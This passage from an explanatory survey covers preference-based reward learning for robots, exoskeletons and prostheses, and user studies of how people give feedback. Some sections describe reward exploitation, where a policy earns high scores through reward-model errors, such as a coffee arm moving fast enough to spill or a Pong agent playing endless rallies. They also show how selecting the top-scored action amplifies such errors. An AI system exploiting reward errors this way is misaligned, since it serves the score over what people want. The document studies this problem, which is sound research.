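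To choose the questions, they trained three reward models on different random samples of the answers. The program drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and showed the person those on which the three models disagreed most. Disagreement was only a rough guide to which answers would be informative, and on some tasks this method worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

### What 700 answers taught

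Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on eight simulated robotics tasks that already had reward functions. They hid those functions from the robot and used them only to measure the result. Contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm read a one- or two-sentence description of each task and then compared clips. With 700 answers, the robots nearly matched ones trained on the true reward in all eight tasks, although the training was less stable. At three to five seconds per answer, the comparisons took 35 to 60 minutes of human work. The evidence is limited because each task had only one run with human answers, and one of the researchers gave the answers for two of the tasks.

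The researchers also had to keep the simulator from revealing information about the task. In the standard versions, an attempt ends when the robot falls over, so the learning algorithm can pick up that falling matters before anyone has answered a question. They replaced this rule with a penalty that the reward model had to learn. They also removed the standard penalty on large motor torques, because people can't see torque in a video. The same problem arises with clips of a real arm, where a motion that strains the motors may look just like one that doesn't.

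Two other tasks had no reward function. A simulated one-legged robot learned from 900 comparisons to do backflips and land upright, and a two-legged one learned from 800 to run on one leg. Each task took less than an hour of human time. The researchers made the comparisons themselves and judged the results by eye.

Longer clips gave the model more information per answer but less per frame, and people needed some time just to understand what a very short clip showed. The researchers therefore chose the shortest clips for which viewing time grew in proportion to clip length. Comparing single frames would have required many more answers.

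### High scores for motions people reject

A reward model is reliable only for motions like those in the clips that people compared. For example, the coffee arm's first clips might show the mug moving at 0.1 to 0.3 metres per second, and its owner might choose the faster clip every time. The reward model then learns to give faster motions higher scores. Because she never compared clips at higher speeds, the score may keep rising at 1 metre per second, where the coffee spills. Reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest, so the arm may learn to move that fast. In this failure, called reward exploitation, the policy earns a high score through an error in the reward model, and the person dislikes the result.

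If the program keeps showing her new clips, she will soon see the arm moving at 0.5 metres per second and choose the slower clip, which corrects the model. If she answers all the questions at the start, the error remains. Christiano and colleagues tested this by collecting comparisons only at the beginning of training. The reward model then captured only part of the true reward, and maximising the predicted reward could produce bizarre behaviour. In the video game Pong, for instance, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played endless rallies.

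The full method collected the person's answers throughout training, with more at the start. Each time the robot's total number of steps doubled, the person answered about half as many questions per step.

### Getting by with fewer labels

PEBBLE, which Kimin Lee, Laura Smith and Pieter Abbeel introduced in 2021, changed two parts of the loop. The robot first explores without any reward, so the first clips show more varied motion than a random policy would produce. The policy also keeps learning from earlier motions, whereas the 2017 algorithm for robots learned only from the latest ones. PEBBLE stores the earlier motions and recalculates their rewards whenever the reward model changes.

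Another approach reuses answers from earlier tasks. Joey Hejna and Dorsa Sadigh's work on few-shot preference learning uses meta-learning, which trains a model on many tasks so that it can adapt to a new one from little data. This helps only if someone has already answered questions about tasks similar enough to the new one.

Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, start from a rough reward that the designer already has. It could be a hand-written rule, such as the distance from the gripper to the object, a function written by a language model, or a reward learned from demonstrations. An obvious way to use a reward learned from demonstrations is to continue training the same network on comparisons. But the sudden change of training signal can damage what the network has learned, and on a simulated button-pressing task this method got stuck at 20% success. Cao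 and colleagues leave the prior reward r⁰ unchanged and train a second network r′ to correct it:

r(s, a) = r⁰(s, a) + r′(s, a, r⁰(s, a))

Here s is the state and a is the action. The comparisons train only r′, using the same loss as before. With the prior learned from demonstrations, this version reached 100% on the button task.

The correction network also receives the prior's value as an input, so it can even correct a prior that ranks states backwards. If the prior gives a good state −0.8 and a bad one +0.8, the network can add 1 to the first and subtract 1 from the second, giving 0.2 and −0.2. In a test with a deliberately reversed prior, the robot still reached 100% success. But the design limits r′ to values between −1 and 1, so if the prior scores a bad state more than 2 points above a good one, no number of answers can put them in the right order.

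PEBBLE's standard schedule on the simulated manipulation tasks is 50 answers every 5,000 steps, or 5,000 answers over 500,000 steps. When Cao and colleagues cut this to 500 answers, PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60%. With a hand-written or language-model prior, the success rate stayed at 85% or above. A prior learned from demonstrations helped less when answers were scarce, because it gave little guidance in situations that the demonstrations didn't cover. A scripted teacher gave the answers in these tests, but a trial with five volunteers and 400 answers also favoured the residual method.

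The researchers then moved policies from simulation to a real Franka arm. After 600,000 steps of training, the arm picked up a cube and brought it to a target in 85% of attempts with the residual method and in none with PEBBLE. On a pushing task, the rates were 70% and 50% after 600,000 steps and 95% and 90% after 800,000, so there the prior mostly saved training time.

### Comparisons from takeovers

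Wang and Fitzgerald trained a reward model on comparisons drawn from corrections. When a person takes over from the robot, the system can similarly compare the person's action with the one the robot was about to take, and infer that the robot's was worse. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) trained the policy directly on such comparisons in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*.

In one system, the robot proposes an action, and a program predicts where the robot would be over the next ten steps, about one second, if it kept repeating that action. The person sees this path on a screen. If it leads to a crash, she takes control for those ten steps. The program saves her actions as a demonstration for the policy to copy. It also records that her first action was better than the robot's, both in the current state and in the next few predicted states.

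Without the predicted states, the robot would learn little about danger, because a person who takes over early keeps it out of dangerous situations. If the person steers the car away from a barrier at ten metres, for example, the robot has no data on what to do at five. The predicted states fill this gap without anyone driving the car that close.

For each pair, the policy π is trained to make the person's action a⁺ more probable relative to the robot's action a⁻:

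loss = −ln σ(β ln π(a⁺ | s) − β ln π(a⁻ | s))

With σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), this is the noisily rational formula again, with the policy's log-probabilities in place of rewards. There is no reward model for the policy to exploit, but training on a mislabeled pair still pushes the policy toward the wrong action.

Some pairs will be wrong, because the method assumes that the person would make the same correction in every predicted state. Gentle steering may be enough now but too little half a second later, when the barrier is closer. Using more predicted states covers more dangerous situations but makes the assumption less accurate. In simulated driving, four steps, or about 0.4 seconds, worked best.

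With a real person supervising, the simulated car learned to reach its destination in 76% of test runs after 10,000 steps, of which the person controlled 2,900. The next best method, Proxy Value Propagation, reached 46%, with the person controlling the car for 4,900 steps. In tests with a program as the supervisor, the policy succeeded in 81% of runs when it learned from both demonstrations and pairs, 42% with only demonstrations, and 4% with only pairs. Cai and colleagues ran all their tests in simulation, on driving and two robot-arm tasks, and they assume that the supervisor always knows the right correction.

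### Reward models for any task

Each of the reward models above covers one task, so a new task needs new comparisons. A general reward model takes a video of a robot and an instruction in words, and scores how well the robot is carrying it out. Developers make these models by fine-tuning vision-language models on robot recordings. Most public recordings show successful demonstrations, so the main difficulty is finding examples of failure.

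In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained a model to score videos of robots from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). They created examples of failure from videos of successes. A language model wrote new instructions for existing videos, so a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot might be paired with "clean the pot", which the robot did not do. They also cut videos short so that the robot appears to stop halfway. An automated check removed doubtful examples. The training set had about 45,000 examples, some of them from RoboArena, a project in which people run robot policies on real arms and rate the results.

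Lee and colleagues tested the model on 2,831 videos whose scores a person had checked. Its predictions were off by 0.67 points on average, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5 mini, the best of the general-purpose models they tested. On the RoboArena videos, which people had scored themselves, the average errors were 0.77 and 0.86, respectively. People rejected wrong scores in the test set but did not score its videos from scratch, so the set leaves out videos where they disagreed with the automatic score.

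The researchers then used the model to train a real robot arm on two tasks and compared it with a person who marked each attempt as a success or failure.

| Source of the reward | Success at moving a toy monkey | Success at opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

Each figure comes from 20 attempts, so the difference between 80% and 90% is only two attempts.

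Robometer, by Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), learns from comparisons as well as progress scores. Its training data contains over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, including failed attempts. In a successful recording, the progress score rises steadily with time, so a frame halfway through counts as 50% done. Failed attempts have no such score. Robometer learns from them through pairs that a program builds without asking anyone:

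- A successful attempt beats a failed one at the same task.
- A recording of the requested task beats a recording of a different one.
- A normal video beats the same video with part of it played backwards, as if the robot had undone its work.

Liang and colleagues used 976 new recordings to test how well reward models rank failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task. Scores could range from −1 for reversed order to 1 for perfect order. Robometer scored 0.64, and the better version of RoboReward scored 0.50. When Robometer was trained on progress scores alone, it scored only 0.31. Adding comparison pairs built without any failed recordings raised its score to 0.54, and adding real failures raised it to 0.64.

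On a real arm, training with Robometer raised success on one task from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes, compared with 55% for RoboReward. However, a reward model that scores well on rankings does not necessarily train good policies. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that a reward can improve a policy without tracking progress faithfully, and that an accurate measure of progress may still be unsuitable for controlling a robot.

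Time is also a poor measure of progress when a robot drops something and picks it up again. In *Event2Reward*, Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026) therefore marked where robots stalled, lost progress or recovered in about 100,000 recordings. Training only requires the model to score a drop lower than both the moment before it and the recovery, by some margin, so nobody had to decide how much progress a dropped cup represents. If those two moments score 0.60 and 0.65 and the margin is 0.1, any score above 0.50 for the drop incurs a penalty.

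After 30 minutes of training on real robots, policies trained with this model succeeded in 60.0% of attempts at precise insertion tasks, compared with 37.8% for Robometer. On easier manipulation tasks, the rates were 90.0% and 81.7%. The improvement took more human work, because people labelled the recordings independently of a language model and third parties settled the disagreements.

All three models therefore still depend on people, who demonstrated tasks, rated attempts or marked events. But they judged whether the robot did the task, and rarely how they would like it done. RoboReward's scale is based on the final state, so an arm that carries the mug uncomfortably close to someone's face can still score 5 if the mug ends up on the table.

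### Agreement with human rankings

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, tested how often reward models rank pairs of robot runs in the same order as people do. They used RoboArena runs in which several policies had tried the same task from similar starting positions and a person had scored each attempt. They compared only pairs with different scores, so random guessing would be right half the time.

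Three models were tested against human comparisons: ReWind, which learns from successful demonstrations and rewound versions of them; GVL, which prompts a general vision-language model to estimate progress; and Dopamine, a vision-language model trained to predict progress. All three agreed with people on 72% to 77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects. Agreement was in the low to mid 60s for reorienting objects and pouring, and between 52% and 62% for using tools.

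The models mostly erred by scoring the robot too high. In one video, a two-armed robot had to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all the models gave high scores because the lid was moving towards the table as it should. In another, a robot spilled nuts beside the plate while pouring, but the scores from GVL and ReWind kept rising.

Tian and colleagues attribute this to a lack of bad examples, since robotics researchers usually filter failures out of their data. They tested this explanation by adding examples of failure to GVL's prompt. Written descriptions made little difference. Adding videos of the failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding moment-by-moment scores for those videos improved it by about 10% on pouring and tool use. However, the examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the gains don't show that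 examples of failure would help with new tasks.

Tian and colleagues accept that artificial failures are useful but argue that they can't replace real ones, because rewinding a successful video never shows a spill. Robometer's results partly support this. Real failures improved its rankings, but the pairs made without them accounted for more of the improvement on the new recordings.

Tian and colleagues also respond to several objections. One is that the models lack senses such as touch, but people found the faults in the same runs without feeling the forces either. Another is that a model could report how uncertain it is instead of learning from more failures. They answer that a model trained only on successes has no data for estimating how often it wrongly approves a failure. Designers could also write precise rules for success, which Tian and colleagues see as a useful addition but hard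 to extend to every situation in an ordinary home. They don't ask researchers to cause accidents on purpose. They mainly ask laboratories and companies to keep and publish the failures that already happen.

Even rare errors in a reward model matter when a robot generates several possible movements and carries out the one with the highest score. If one movement in 20 knocks the bowl but scores higher than any clean movement, a robot that picks at random will hit the bowl 5% of the time. A robot that generates 20 movements and picks the highest-scoring one will hit it about 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰).

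Reinforcement learning selects in a similar way over thousands of attempts. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, RoboReward often gave the top score when the arm picked up the wrong object. The system counted this as success, ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. Lee, Liang and Nie and their colleagues all kept their reward models fixed while the policy trained, so no new human answers could correct such an error. In the 2017 loop, someone comparing a later pair of clips would probably have seen the arm holding the wrong object and chosen the other clip.

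## Tuning exoskeletons and prostheses to the wearer's preference

A leg exoskeleton is a motorised frame worn to help a person walk, and a powered prosthesis replaces a missing part of the leg. Both have a few settings, such as how hard the device pushes at the hip and at what point in each step, and the best values differ from person to person. Finding these values is a much smaller problem than training a neural network to do a backflip, but every trial of an exoskeleton takes a person's time and strength, while a simulated robot can try thousands of motions on its own.

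### Tuning by energy use

Engineers have often tuned these devices to reduce the energy the wearer uses, a method called human-in-the-loop optimization. Zhang, Fiers and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published an influential version in *Science* in 2017. Steven Collins, one of the engineers, thought existing exoskeletons had not improved walking as much as they should (quoted in Kulick, 2017, *Carnegie Mellon Develops Landmark Achievement in Walking Technology*).

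The wearer walks in a mask that measures her oxygen intake and carbon dioxide output, from which a program calculates her energy use. An evolutionary algorithm tries a batch of settings, then draws the next batch closer to those with which she used the least energy. Zhang and colleagues tuned four settings this way: the size of the push, when it peaks, how long it takes to rise, and how long it takes to fall.

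Each measurement is slow because breathing takes minutes to adjust to a change in effort. In *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), people walked for five minutes per condition, and only the last three minutes counted. At that rate, testing 20 settings would take 100 minutes of walking. In *Human-in-the-loop optimization of hip assistance with a soft exosuit during walking*, Ding, Kim and colleagues (2018) name long protocols and noisy signals as the method's practical problems. They estimated energy use from a model of how the body responds, and needed 20 rounds to tune two settings.

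*Comparing optimized exoskeleton assistance of the hip, knee, and ankle* (2021) tuned assistance at all three joints for four people and cut the energy they used to walk by 50%. However, ten powerful motors beside the treadmill drove the device, so the result shows how much energy assistance can save rather than how much a portable exoskeleton saves.

Energy use also leaves out much of what a wearer cares about, such as comfort and balance. With some devices, such as Wandercraft's Atalante exoskeleton, it can't show which way of walking suits the wearer. Atalante uses 12 motorised joints to move the legs of people who can't move them themselves, so they don't have to make any effort to walk.

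### Asking which gait was better

*Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues, 2019) instead used the preferences of people wearing Atalante. Its algorithm, CoSpar, chooses from a library of gaits that engineers computed in advance to keep the exoskeleton upright. The wearer walks with one gait for as long as she likes, then with another, and says which she preferred or that she has no preference. She can also suggest a change, such as a slightly longer step. Such suggestions are coactive feedback, like the improved paths that the household robots learned from.

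The program assumes that every gait has a utility f to the wearer, a number that she can't state but that guides her answers. Each time she judges a gait, some random error with standard deviation σ affects her impression. The probability that she prefers gait B to gait A is then:

P(B over A) = F((f(B) − f(A)) / (√2 σ))

where F is the cumulative bell curve, which rises from 0 to 1. It plays the same role as the noisily rational model and has a similar shape.

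CoSpar estimates f with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole curves in which the utilities of similar gaits are strongly correlated and those of very different gaits are hardly correlated at all. The designer doesn't have to choose features or assume that the reward is a weighted sum. The estimated curve can peak anywhere in the range, and every answer about one gait also informs the estimates for similar gaits.

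Take three step lengths: short, medium and long. Before the first trial, each has an estimated utility of 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Let neighbouring lengths have a correlation of 0.5. With the usual formula, doubling the distance raises the correlation to the fourth power, so short and long have a correlation of only about 0.06. The wearer tries the short step, then the medium one, and prefers the medium. With σ = 0.5, each estimate moves by about 0.54 times the difference between that length's correlations with the medium and short steps:

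| Step length | Correlation with medium | Correlation with short | New estimate | Chance of being tried next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.5 | 1 | −0.27 | 15% (was 37%) |
| Medium | 1 | 0.5 | +0.27 | 40% (was 26%) |
| Long | 0.5 | 0.06 | +0.24 | 45% (was 37%) |

She has never tried the long step, but its estimate has risen almost as much as the medium step's. To choose the next gait, CoSpar draws one random curve that fits its current estimates and uncertainty, then picks the gait where that curve is highest. This method mostly tests gaits that look good but still tries uncertain ones. The long step is now the most likely choice, partly because a random smooth curve peaks more often at an end of the range than in the middle.

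If the wearer also asks for a slightly longer step, the program records that she prefers the long step to the medium one, as if she had compared them. The designer can give such suggestions less weight than real comparisons, because the wearer hasn't felt the gait she is asking for.

### Testing CoSpar

Three able-bodied people walked in the Atalante exoskeleton 20 times each while the CoSpar algorithm searched for each person's preferred step length among 15 options between 8 and 18 centimetres. Participants found it hard to remember more than two gaits, so they compared each trial only with the one before. After five trials, CoSpar had narrowed the search to a fairly small range of step lengths.

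The researchers then had each person walk with the step lengths that had the highest, average and lowest estimated utility, in random order and without knowing which was which. All three people ranked them as the program had predicted. Guessing would give the right order one time in six, so the chance of getting all three rankings right by guessing is 1 in 216. The test was easy, though, because the best and worst of 15 step lengths are far apart.

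One of the three people repeated the procedure with two parameters at once, first step length and duration, then step length and width. That person's rankings again matched the estimates. In simulations with two parameters, suggestions improved the search in every version tested.

### Searching one line at a time

After each answer, CoSpar updates its estimate for every gait in the library, including the correlations between all pairs of gaits. With ten values for each parameter, two parameters give 100 gaits and six give a million. Tucker and colleagues found that four parameters made the wait between trials inconvenient and five made the method impractical.

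*Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (Tucker, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) presents LineCoSpar, an algorithm that limits how many gaits it has to consider when there are many parameters to tune. In each round, it draws a line in a random direction through the gait that currently looks best. It considers only the points on that line and the gaits the wearer has already tried or suggested. With ten points per line, that is at most 68 gaits by the thirtieth trial, however many parameters there are.

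A single line will usually miss the best gait, but if a point on it looks better than the current favourite, the next line goes through that point in a new direction. The search can therefore move through the whole space one line at a time. It should work especially well when parameters are linked, for example if people who like short steps also like quick ones. In simulations with six parameters, LineCoSpar found good gaits in about 20 trials when it also received suggestions. It replaced the bell curve with the noisily rational formula, which tolerates surprising answers better and gave better results.

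Six able-bodied volunteers who had never worn an exoskeleton tested the program. It tuned step length, duration, width and height, and the pelvis's sideways and forward tilt. Each person spent about an hour on setup and an hour in the exoskeleton, and completed 30 trials. The researchers then had participants compare the gait that the program rated best with four random ones, without telling them that this test phase had begun.

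| Person | Height | Preferred step length | Times the chosen gait won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.85 m | 8.4 cm | 3 of 4 |
| 2 | 1.67 m | 13.6 cm | 4 of 4 |
| 3 | 1.64 m | 13.7 cm | 4 of 4 |
| 4 | 1.80 m | 12.7 cm | 1 of 4 |
| 5 | 1.63 m | 16.1 cm | 4 of 4 |
| 6 | 1.66 m | 17.7 cm | 4 of 4 |

The preferred step lengths covered almost the whole available range, and the tallest person preferred the shortest steps, so a rule based on body size would have worked poorly. The method seems to have failed for the fourth person, but with only four comparisons, bad luck or careless answers could also explain the result.

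Overall, the chosen gait won 20 of its 24 comparisons with random gaits, or 83%. That is far better than chance, but it doesn't mean that the program found the best gait. If a wearer always answered consistently, a gait that was better than 83% of the library would win 83% of such comparisons, though one gait in six would still be better. The comparisons show that the program found a good region, and comparing the chosen gait with similar ones would be a harder test.

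### Ankle and hip exoskeletons

In devices that assist people who can already walk, the settings describe the torque, or turning force, that the motors apply during each step. *User preference optimization for control of ankle exoskeletons* (Lee, Shetty and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that tuned four of these settings. The researchers first trained a neural network on preferences from an earlier study. According to the University of Michigan's *Choosing exoskeleton settings like a Pandora radio station*, an evolutionary algorithm then varied the torque profiles those earlier users had liked, and the network ranked the variations. The new user compared a highly ranked profile with her previous choice, and her answer shaped the next set of variations.

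Starting from other people's preferences gives the program a sensible first guess, but someone has to collect those preferences beforehand. Liu and colleagues report that the method takes 50 rounds to tune four settings. They consider the need for earlier data a particular problem in rehabilitation, where collecting it is expensive, and they doubt that a network trained on some people will suit others.

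Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri (2025), in *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences*, needed only 12 comparisons and no earlier data to learn a wearer's preference. Eight healthy people walked on a treadmill in eWalk, a hip exoskeleton weighing 5 kg. For each comparison, they walked for 20 seconds with one torque profile, 5 seconds without assistance and 20 seconds with another, so all 12 took nine minutes of walking. The program chose from only 40 random profiles. In principle, six perfectly reliable yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one of 40 options, so 12 leave some room for mistakes.

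The program learned a weighted sum of six features of the profile, such as the peak torque and when it occurs. A weighted sum is faster to learn than a Gaussian process but can represent fewer preferences. If a wearer likes a peak of 6.5 newton-metres better than either 5 or 8, no weight on peak torque can express that, because a weighted sum can only change in one direction as a feature increases. Ramella and colleagues acknowledge that the linear reward is a limitation.

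Ramella and colleagues then compared each person's preferred profile with versions that changed the size or timing of the torque. Most people still chose the original. However, four of the eight did not reliably choose it when the rise time changed, even though the change was 7% of the step cycle in a range only 10% wide. The researchers think that people hardly notice the rise time once the peak comes at the right moment. Twelve answers may also have been too few to determine all six features.

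Liu and colleagues used 20 comparisons to tune six numbers that define the torque curve of a 3.8 kg hip exoskeleton. Like CoSpar, their method estimates utility with a Gaussian process, but in each round it offers one setting that looks good but is still uncertain and another closer to the best estimate so far. It draws 90% of the candidates from the region that has looked best and the rest at random, in case the best setting is somewhere else. If the wearer has no preference, the program records one vote for each option, which favors neither but increases the certainty that their utilities are close.

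Five able-bodied people already familiar with the exoskeleton tuned it at three walking speeds. Each session took about 21 minutes, including a test against random profiles. Participants preferred the tuned profile in 90.7% of these comparisons. They chose it less often when the random profile was similar, which suggests that people can't feel small differences. Past a certain point, asking more questions would therefore refine the profile in ways the wearer couldn't feel.

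### Would the answers be the same next time?

Tuning a device to a wearer's preference is of little use if that preference changes greatly within a few days. Liu and colleagues ran the whole procedure twice per task, starting afresh each time, so they could have tested how consistent each person's preferences were. But they averaged the preferred settings over trials and reported how often they beat random profiles, not how closely one person's two results agreed. Two very different settings can each beat most random profiles, so a high win rate doesn't show that a person's preference was stable.

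The other exoskeleton studies tested the result right after tuning, while the wearer was still used to the session's gaits, so they show only that people answer consistently within a session. To measure repeatability across days, researchers would need to tune the device again a week later without using the old answers, then let the wearer compare the two results. If she couldn't tell them apart, the difference wouldn't matter.

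### Prostheses

Prostheses also need to be tuned in few trials. *A Sample-Efficient Black-Box Optimizer to Train Policies for Human-in-the-Loop Systems* (Thatte, Duan and Geyer, 2017) presents a preference-based method for both prostheses and exoskeletons. It gives three reasons for this approach: it is difficult to define what the device should optimize, hard to model the person and device together, and costly to repeat experiments on real hardware. The method picks the trial expected to reveal the most about the best setting. CoSpar's random sampling is simpler because it doesn't calculate this.

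One important setting on a prosthetic ankle is stiffness, or how strongly the joint resists bending as the wearer rolls over her foot. Ramella and colleagues describe a study that compared several machine-learning techniques for predicting the stiffness people prefer from measurements of how they walk. An accurate prediction would give the wearer a good starting point before she answered any questions, much as earlier users' preferences did for the ankle exoskeleton. She would still need to answer some, because two people who walk alike can prefer different stiffnesses.

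### Is the preferred setting a good one?

Wearers can prefer settings that are bad for them. To limit this risk, the studies offer only options that the engineers have already accepted. Atalante's library contains only stable gaits, Liu and colleagues clip every setting to a safe range, and Ramella and colleagues kept the peak torque between 5 and 8 newton-metres because stronger assistance could be uncomfortable or make people march.

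Liu and colleagues measured how preferred settings affect energy use. With two or three participants, walking took 14.5% to 15.4% less energy with the tuned assistance than with the exoskeleton worn but switched off. A switched-off exoskeleton adds weight, so a potential buyer would care more about the comparison with wearing no exoskeleton. That saving was 8.6% at the slowest speed and 13.0% at the fastest, but only 4.5% on an 800-metre outdoor route.

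These results show that comfortable settings can also save energy, but not that people prefer the settings that save the most. In two people, random profiles raised muscle activity by about a fifth compared with the preferred ones. The researchers did not compare energy use under preferred settings with energy use under settings tuned to reduce it. Testing both in the same people would show how much extra energy they are willing to use for comfort.

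Ramella and colleagues didn't measure energy use, but they did record when the exoskeleton worked against its wearer. On average, the profiles people chose wasted a smaller share of power this way than the ones they rejected. The wearers didn't see these figures, so their sense of comfort seems to track at least one mechanical measure of good assistance.

The relationship between preference and stability seems to differ between wearers. In a statically stable gait, the centre of mass stays above the feet, so the wearer could stop at any moment without falling. Normal walking is more dynamic, with the body briefly falling forward onto the next foot. Tucker and colleagues took a cost function that engineers use for walking robots, fitted it to the LineCoSpar choices of five of their six participants and used it to predict the sixth's, repeating this for each participant. It predicted between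 62.5% and 100% of each person's choices, except for the fifth person in the table above, for whom it predicted only 12.5%. A measure that rewards static balance predicted all of that person's choices.

The researchers also report that a simple measure of dynamic stability explains the preferences of everyone but the fifth person, but in their own data it predicted only half of the third person's choices and 37.5% of the sixth's. It is safer to conclude that no single measure of stability explains what everyone wants, so a designer who optimized for one would give some wearers a gait they dislike.

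Someone recovering from a stroke may prefer strong assistance, while her therapist wants the device to help less so that she uses her own muscles. Liu and colleagues count a reduction in muscle activity as a success, which makes sense for a tired hiker but not always for rehabilitation. They suggest using both patients' feedback and clinicians' evaluations as preferences, but a program with a single utility function would treat disagreement between the two as noise and learn a compromise. It would need a separate utility function for each, and someone would have to decide how much weight each gets.

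Everyone in these exoskeleton tests was also able-bodied, although Atalante is meant for people who can't walk unaided. Tucker and colleagues expect people with paraplegia to have different preferences. For example, they may feel little or nothing in their legs and so have to judge a gait by their balance and upper-body movement.

### Preferences that change with practice

Walking with an exoskeleton takes practice, and a beginner may prefer short, slow steps that she later finds tedious. CoSpar and similar methods assume that her utility for each gait stays the same. If she prefers short steps in the first ten trials and long ones in the next ten, they treat the contradiction as noise and may settle on a medium step that she never preferred.

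The Gaussian process allows a simple remedy, because each answer can have its own noise level σ. A designer could raise σ for older answers so that they gradually count for less. The estimate could then change as she learns, but useful answers would also lose weight, so she would have to answer more questions. Tucker and colleagues leave changing preferences to future work.

The studies differed in how much practice people had before tuning. LineCoSpar's volunteers had never worn an exoskeleton, so the program learned what beginners like in their first hour. Ramella's participants first walked for ten minutes with a fixed profile in the middle of the range, and all of them came to prefer a different profile. Liu's participants were already familiar with their exoskeleton.

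Preferences can also change from one minute to the next as walking speed changes. Liu's participants preferred higher peak torques at faster speeds, so a single setting would be too weak when they walked fast or too strong when they walked slowly. The exoskeleton therefore estimates walking speed from the duration of each step cycle and switches to the settings the wearer chose for that speed.

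## How people teach robots in user studies

The methods in the earlier sections rely on assumptions about the person teaching, for example that she pushes a robot arm only when its path is wrong. Some researchers let people teach a robot in their own way, then compare what people do with what the learning algorithm requires.

### Rewarding a simulated cook

In reinforcement learning, a fixed rule usually sets the reward, but a person can also give it by hand. Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal studied how people do this by building a computer game in which a simulated robot named Sophie learns to bake a cake. Sophie can turn left or right and pick up, put down and use objects. The MIT Media Lab's summary, *Sophie's Kitchen*, describes a study in which 18 people taught Sophie in the lab using only a slider that sent rewards between −1 and 1.

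All but one of them succeeded, though how long they took depended heavily on their strategy. A standard algorithm credits each reward to what the robot has just done, but people also gave rewards to encourage what they hoped it would do next. If Sophie has just turned left to face the eggs and the person sends +1 to encourage it to pick them up, the algorithm credits the turn, so Sophie becomes more likely to turn left again, away from the eggs.

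People also gave more positive rewards than negative ones, which can teach a robot to go in circles. Say a person gives 1 for each step toward the oven, −0.5 for each step back and 10 when the cake goes in. A robot that steps forward and back 25 times before putting the cake in collects an extra 12.5. The shaping bonus in the first section avoids this by subtracting as much for a step back as it adds for a step forward. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier research in which robots that treated human feedback as a reward to maximise often fell into such loops.

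Thomaz and Breazeal (2005) proposed giving the robot a separate channel for guidance, making its learning more visible to the teacher, and having it respond to errors. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), they reported that a version of Sophie that accepted guidance did significantly better on several measures in a second user study. When they later added a button just for encouragement, people used the reward signal less for that purpose.

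### Feedback that depends on the learner

Sophie's teachers also changed how they gave rewards as they came to understand how Sophie learned. MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people judge the same action differently depending on how well the learner has been doing. They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. They told each worker that the dog was already bad, alright or good at the task. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog took a detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest safe path.

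The dog's behaviour was fixed in advance. It made two runs at its usual level and then took the detour on the third. After each step, participants gave a rating on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats). The researchers compared the groups' ratings of the first step of the third run, which was the same in every group.

| Dog's first two runs | Average rating of the same step |
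|---|---|
| Bad (through the green squares) | +9.8 |
| Alright (the detour) | −18.3 |
| Good (the shortest safe path) | −10.8 |

People rewarded the step when it was an improvement and punished it otherwise. The difference between the two negative ratings was not significant.

A fixed reward can't reproduce this pattern, because it gives the same step the same value every time. MacGlashan and colleagues instead model feedback with the advantage function, which measures how much better an action is than the learner's usual behaviour:

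A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q is the value of taking action a in state s and then continuing as usual, and V is the value of the learner's usual behaviour from that state. Suppose the path through the green squares is worth 0, the detour 6 and the shortest safe path 10. The detour then has an advantage of +6 for the bad dog, 0 for the alright dog and −4 for the good one. These signs match the ratings for the bad and good dogs. But people gave the alright dog −18.3 for repeating its usual path, although the model predicts no feedback for this. They may have expected it to improve after two rounds of training, or judged it partly by a fixed standard.

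TAMER, an earlier method, trains a robot to predict the feedback for each action and choose the action with the highest prediction. MacGlashan and colleagues found a case in which praise made such a robot stop doing the right thing. Their robot, a small wheeled TurtleBot, was supposed to stay still whenever it saw a ball and drive forward if it saw only a cylinder. They used a rapid burst of rewards to train it to stay. When it then saw both objects, it correctly stayed, but after they gave it a single reward, it drove forward.

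Suppose the robot predicts a reward of 5 for staying and 4 for driving forward. The robot stays, and the trainer gives it a reward of 1. TAMER uses this reward to update its prediction for staying. If the prediction moves halfway towards 1, it drops to 3, below the 4 for driving forward.

MacGlashan and colleagues' own method, COACH, uses the feedback f to change the policy π directly:

θ′ = θ + αf ∇ln π(a | s)

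In this formula θ stands for the policy's parameters, not the weights of a reward. The last term is the direction of change in θ that makes the action more likely. Any positive feedback therefore makes the action more likely, and negative feedback makes it less likely. A trainer can reward an action less as the robot masters it without making the robot unlearn it. If people's feedback matches the advantage function, the method converges to a policy that no small change would improve.

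With COACH, the TurtleBot learned five behaviours in less than two minutes each. With TAMER, it learned the three simpler ones but not the two that the trainer taught by combining simpler skills. One of the researchers did the training, so the experiment doesn't show how well COACH works for people who don't know the algorithm. COACH allows for reaction time by applying feedback to what the robot did about 0.2 seconds earlier, but a reward meant to encourage the next action, like those Sophie's teachers gave, would still reinforce the wrong one.

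### Teaching by moving the arm

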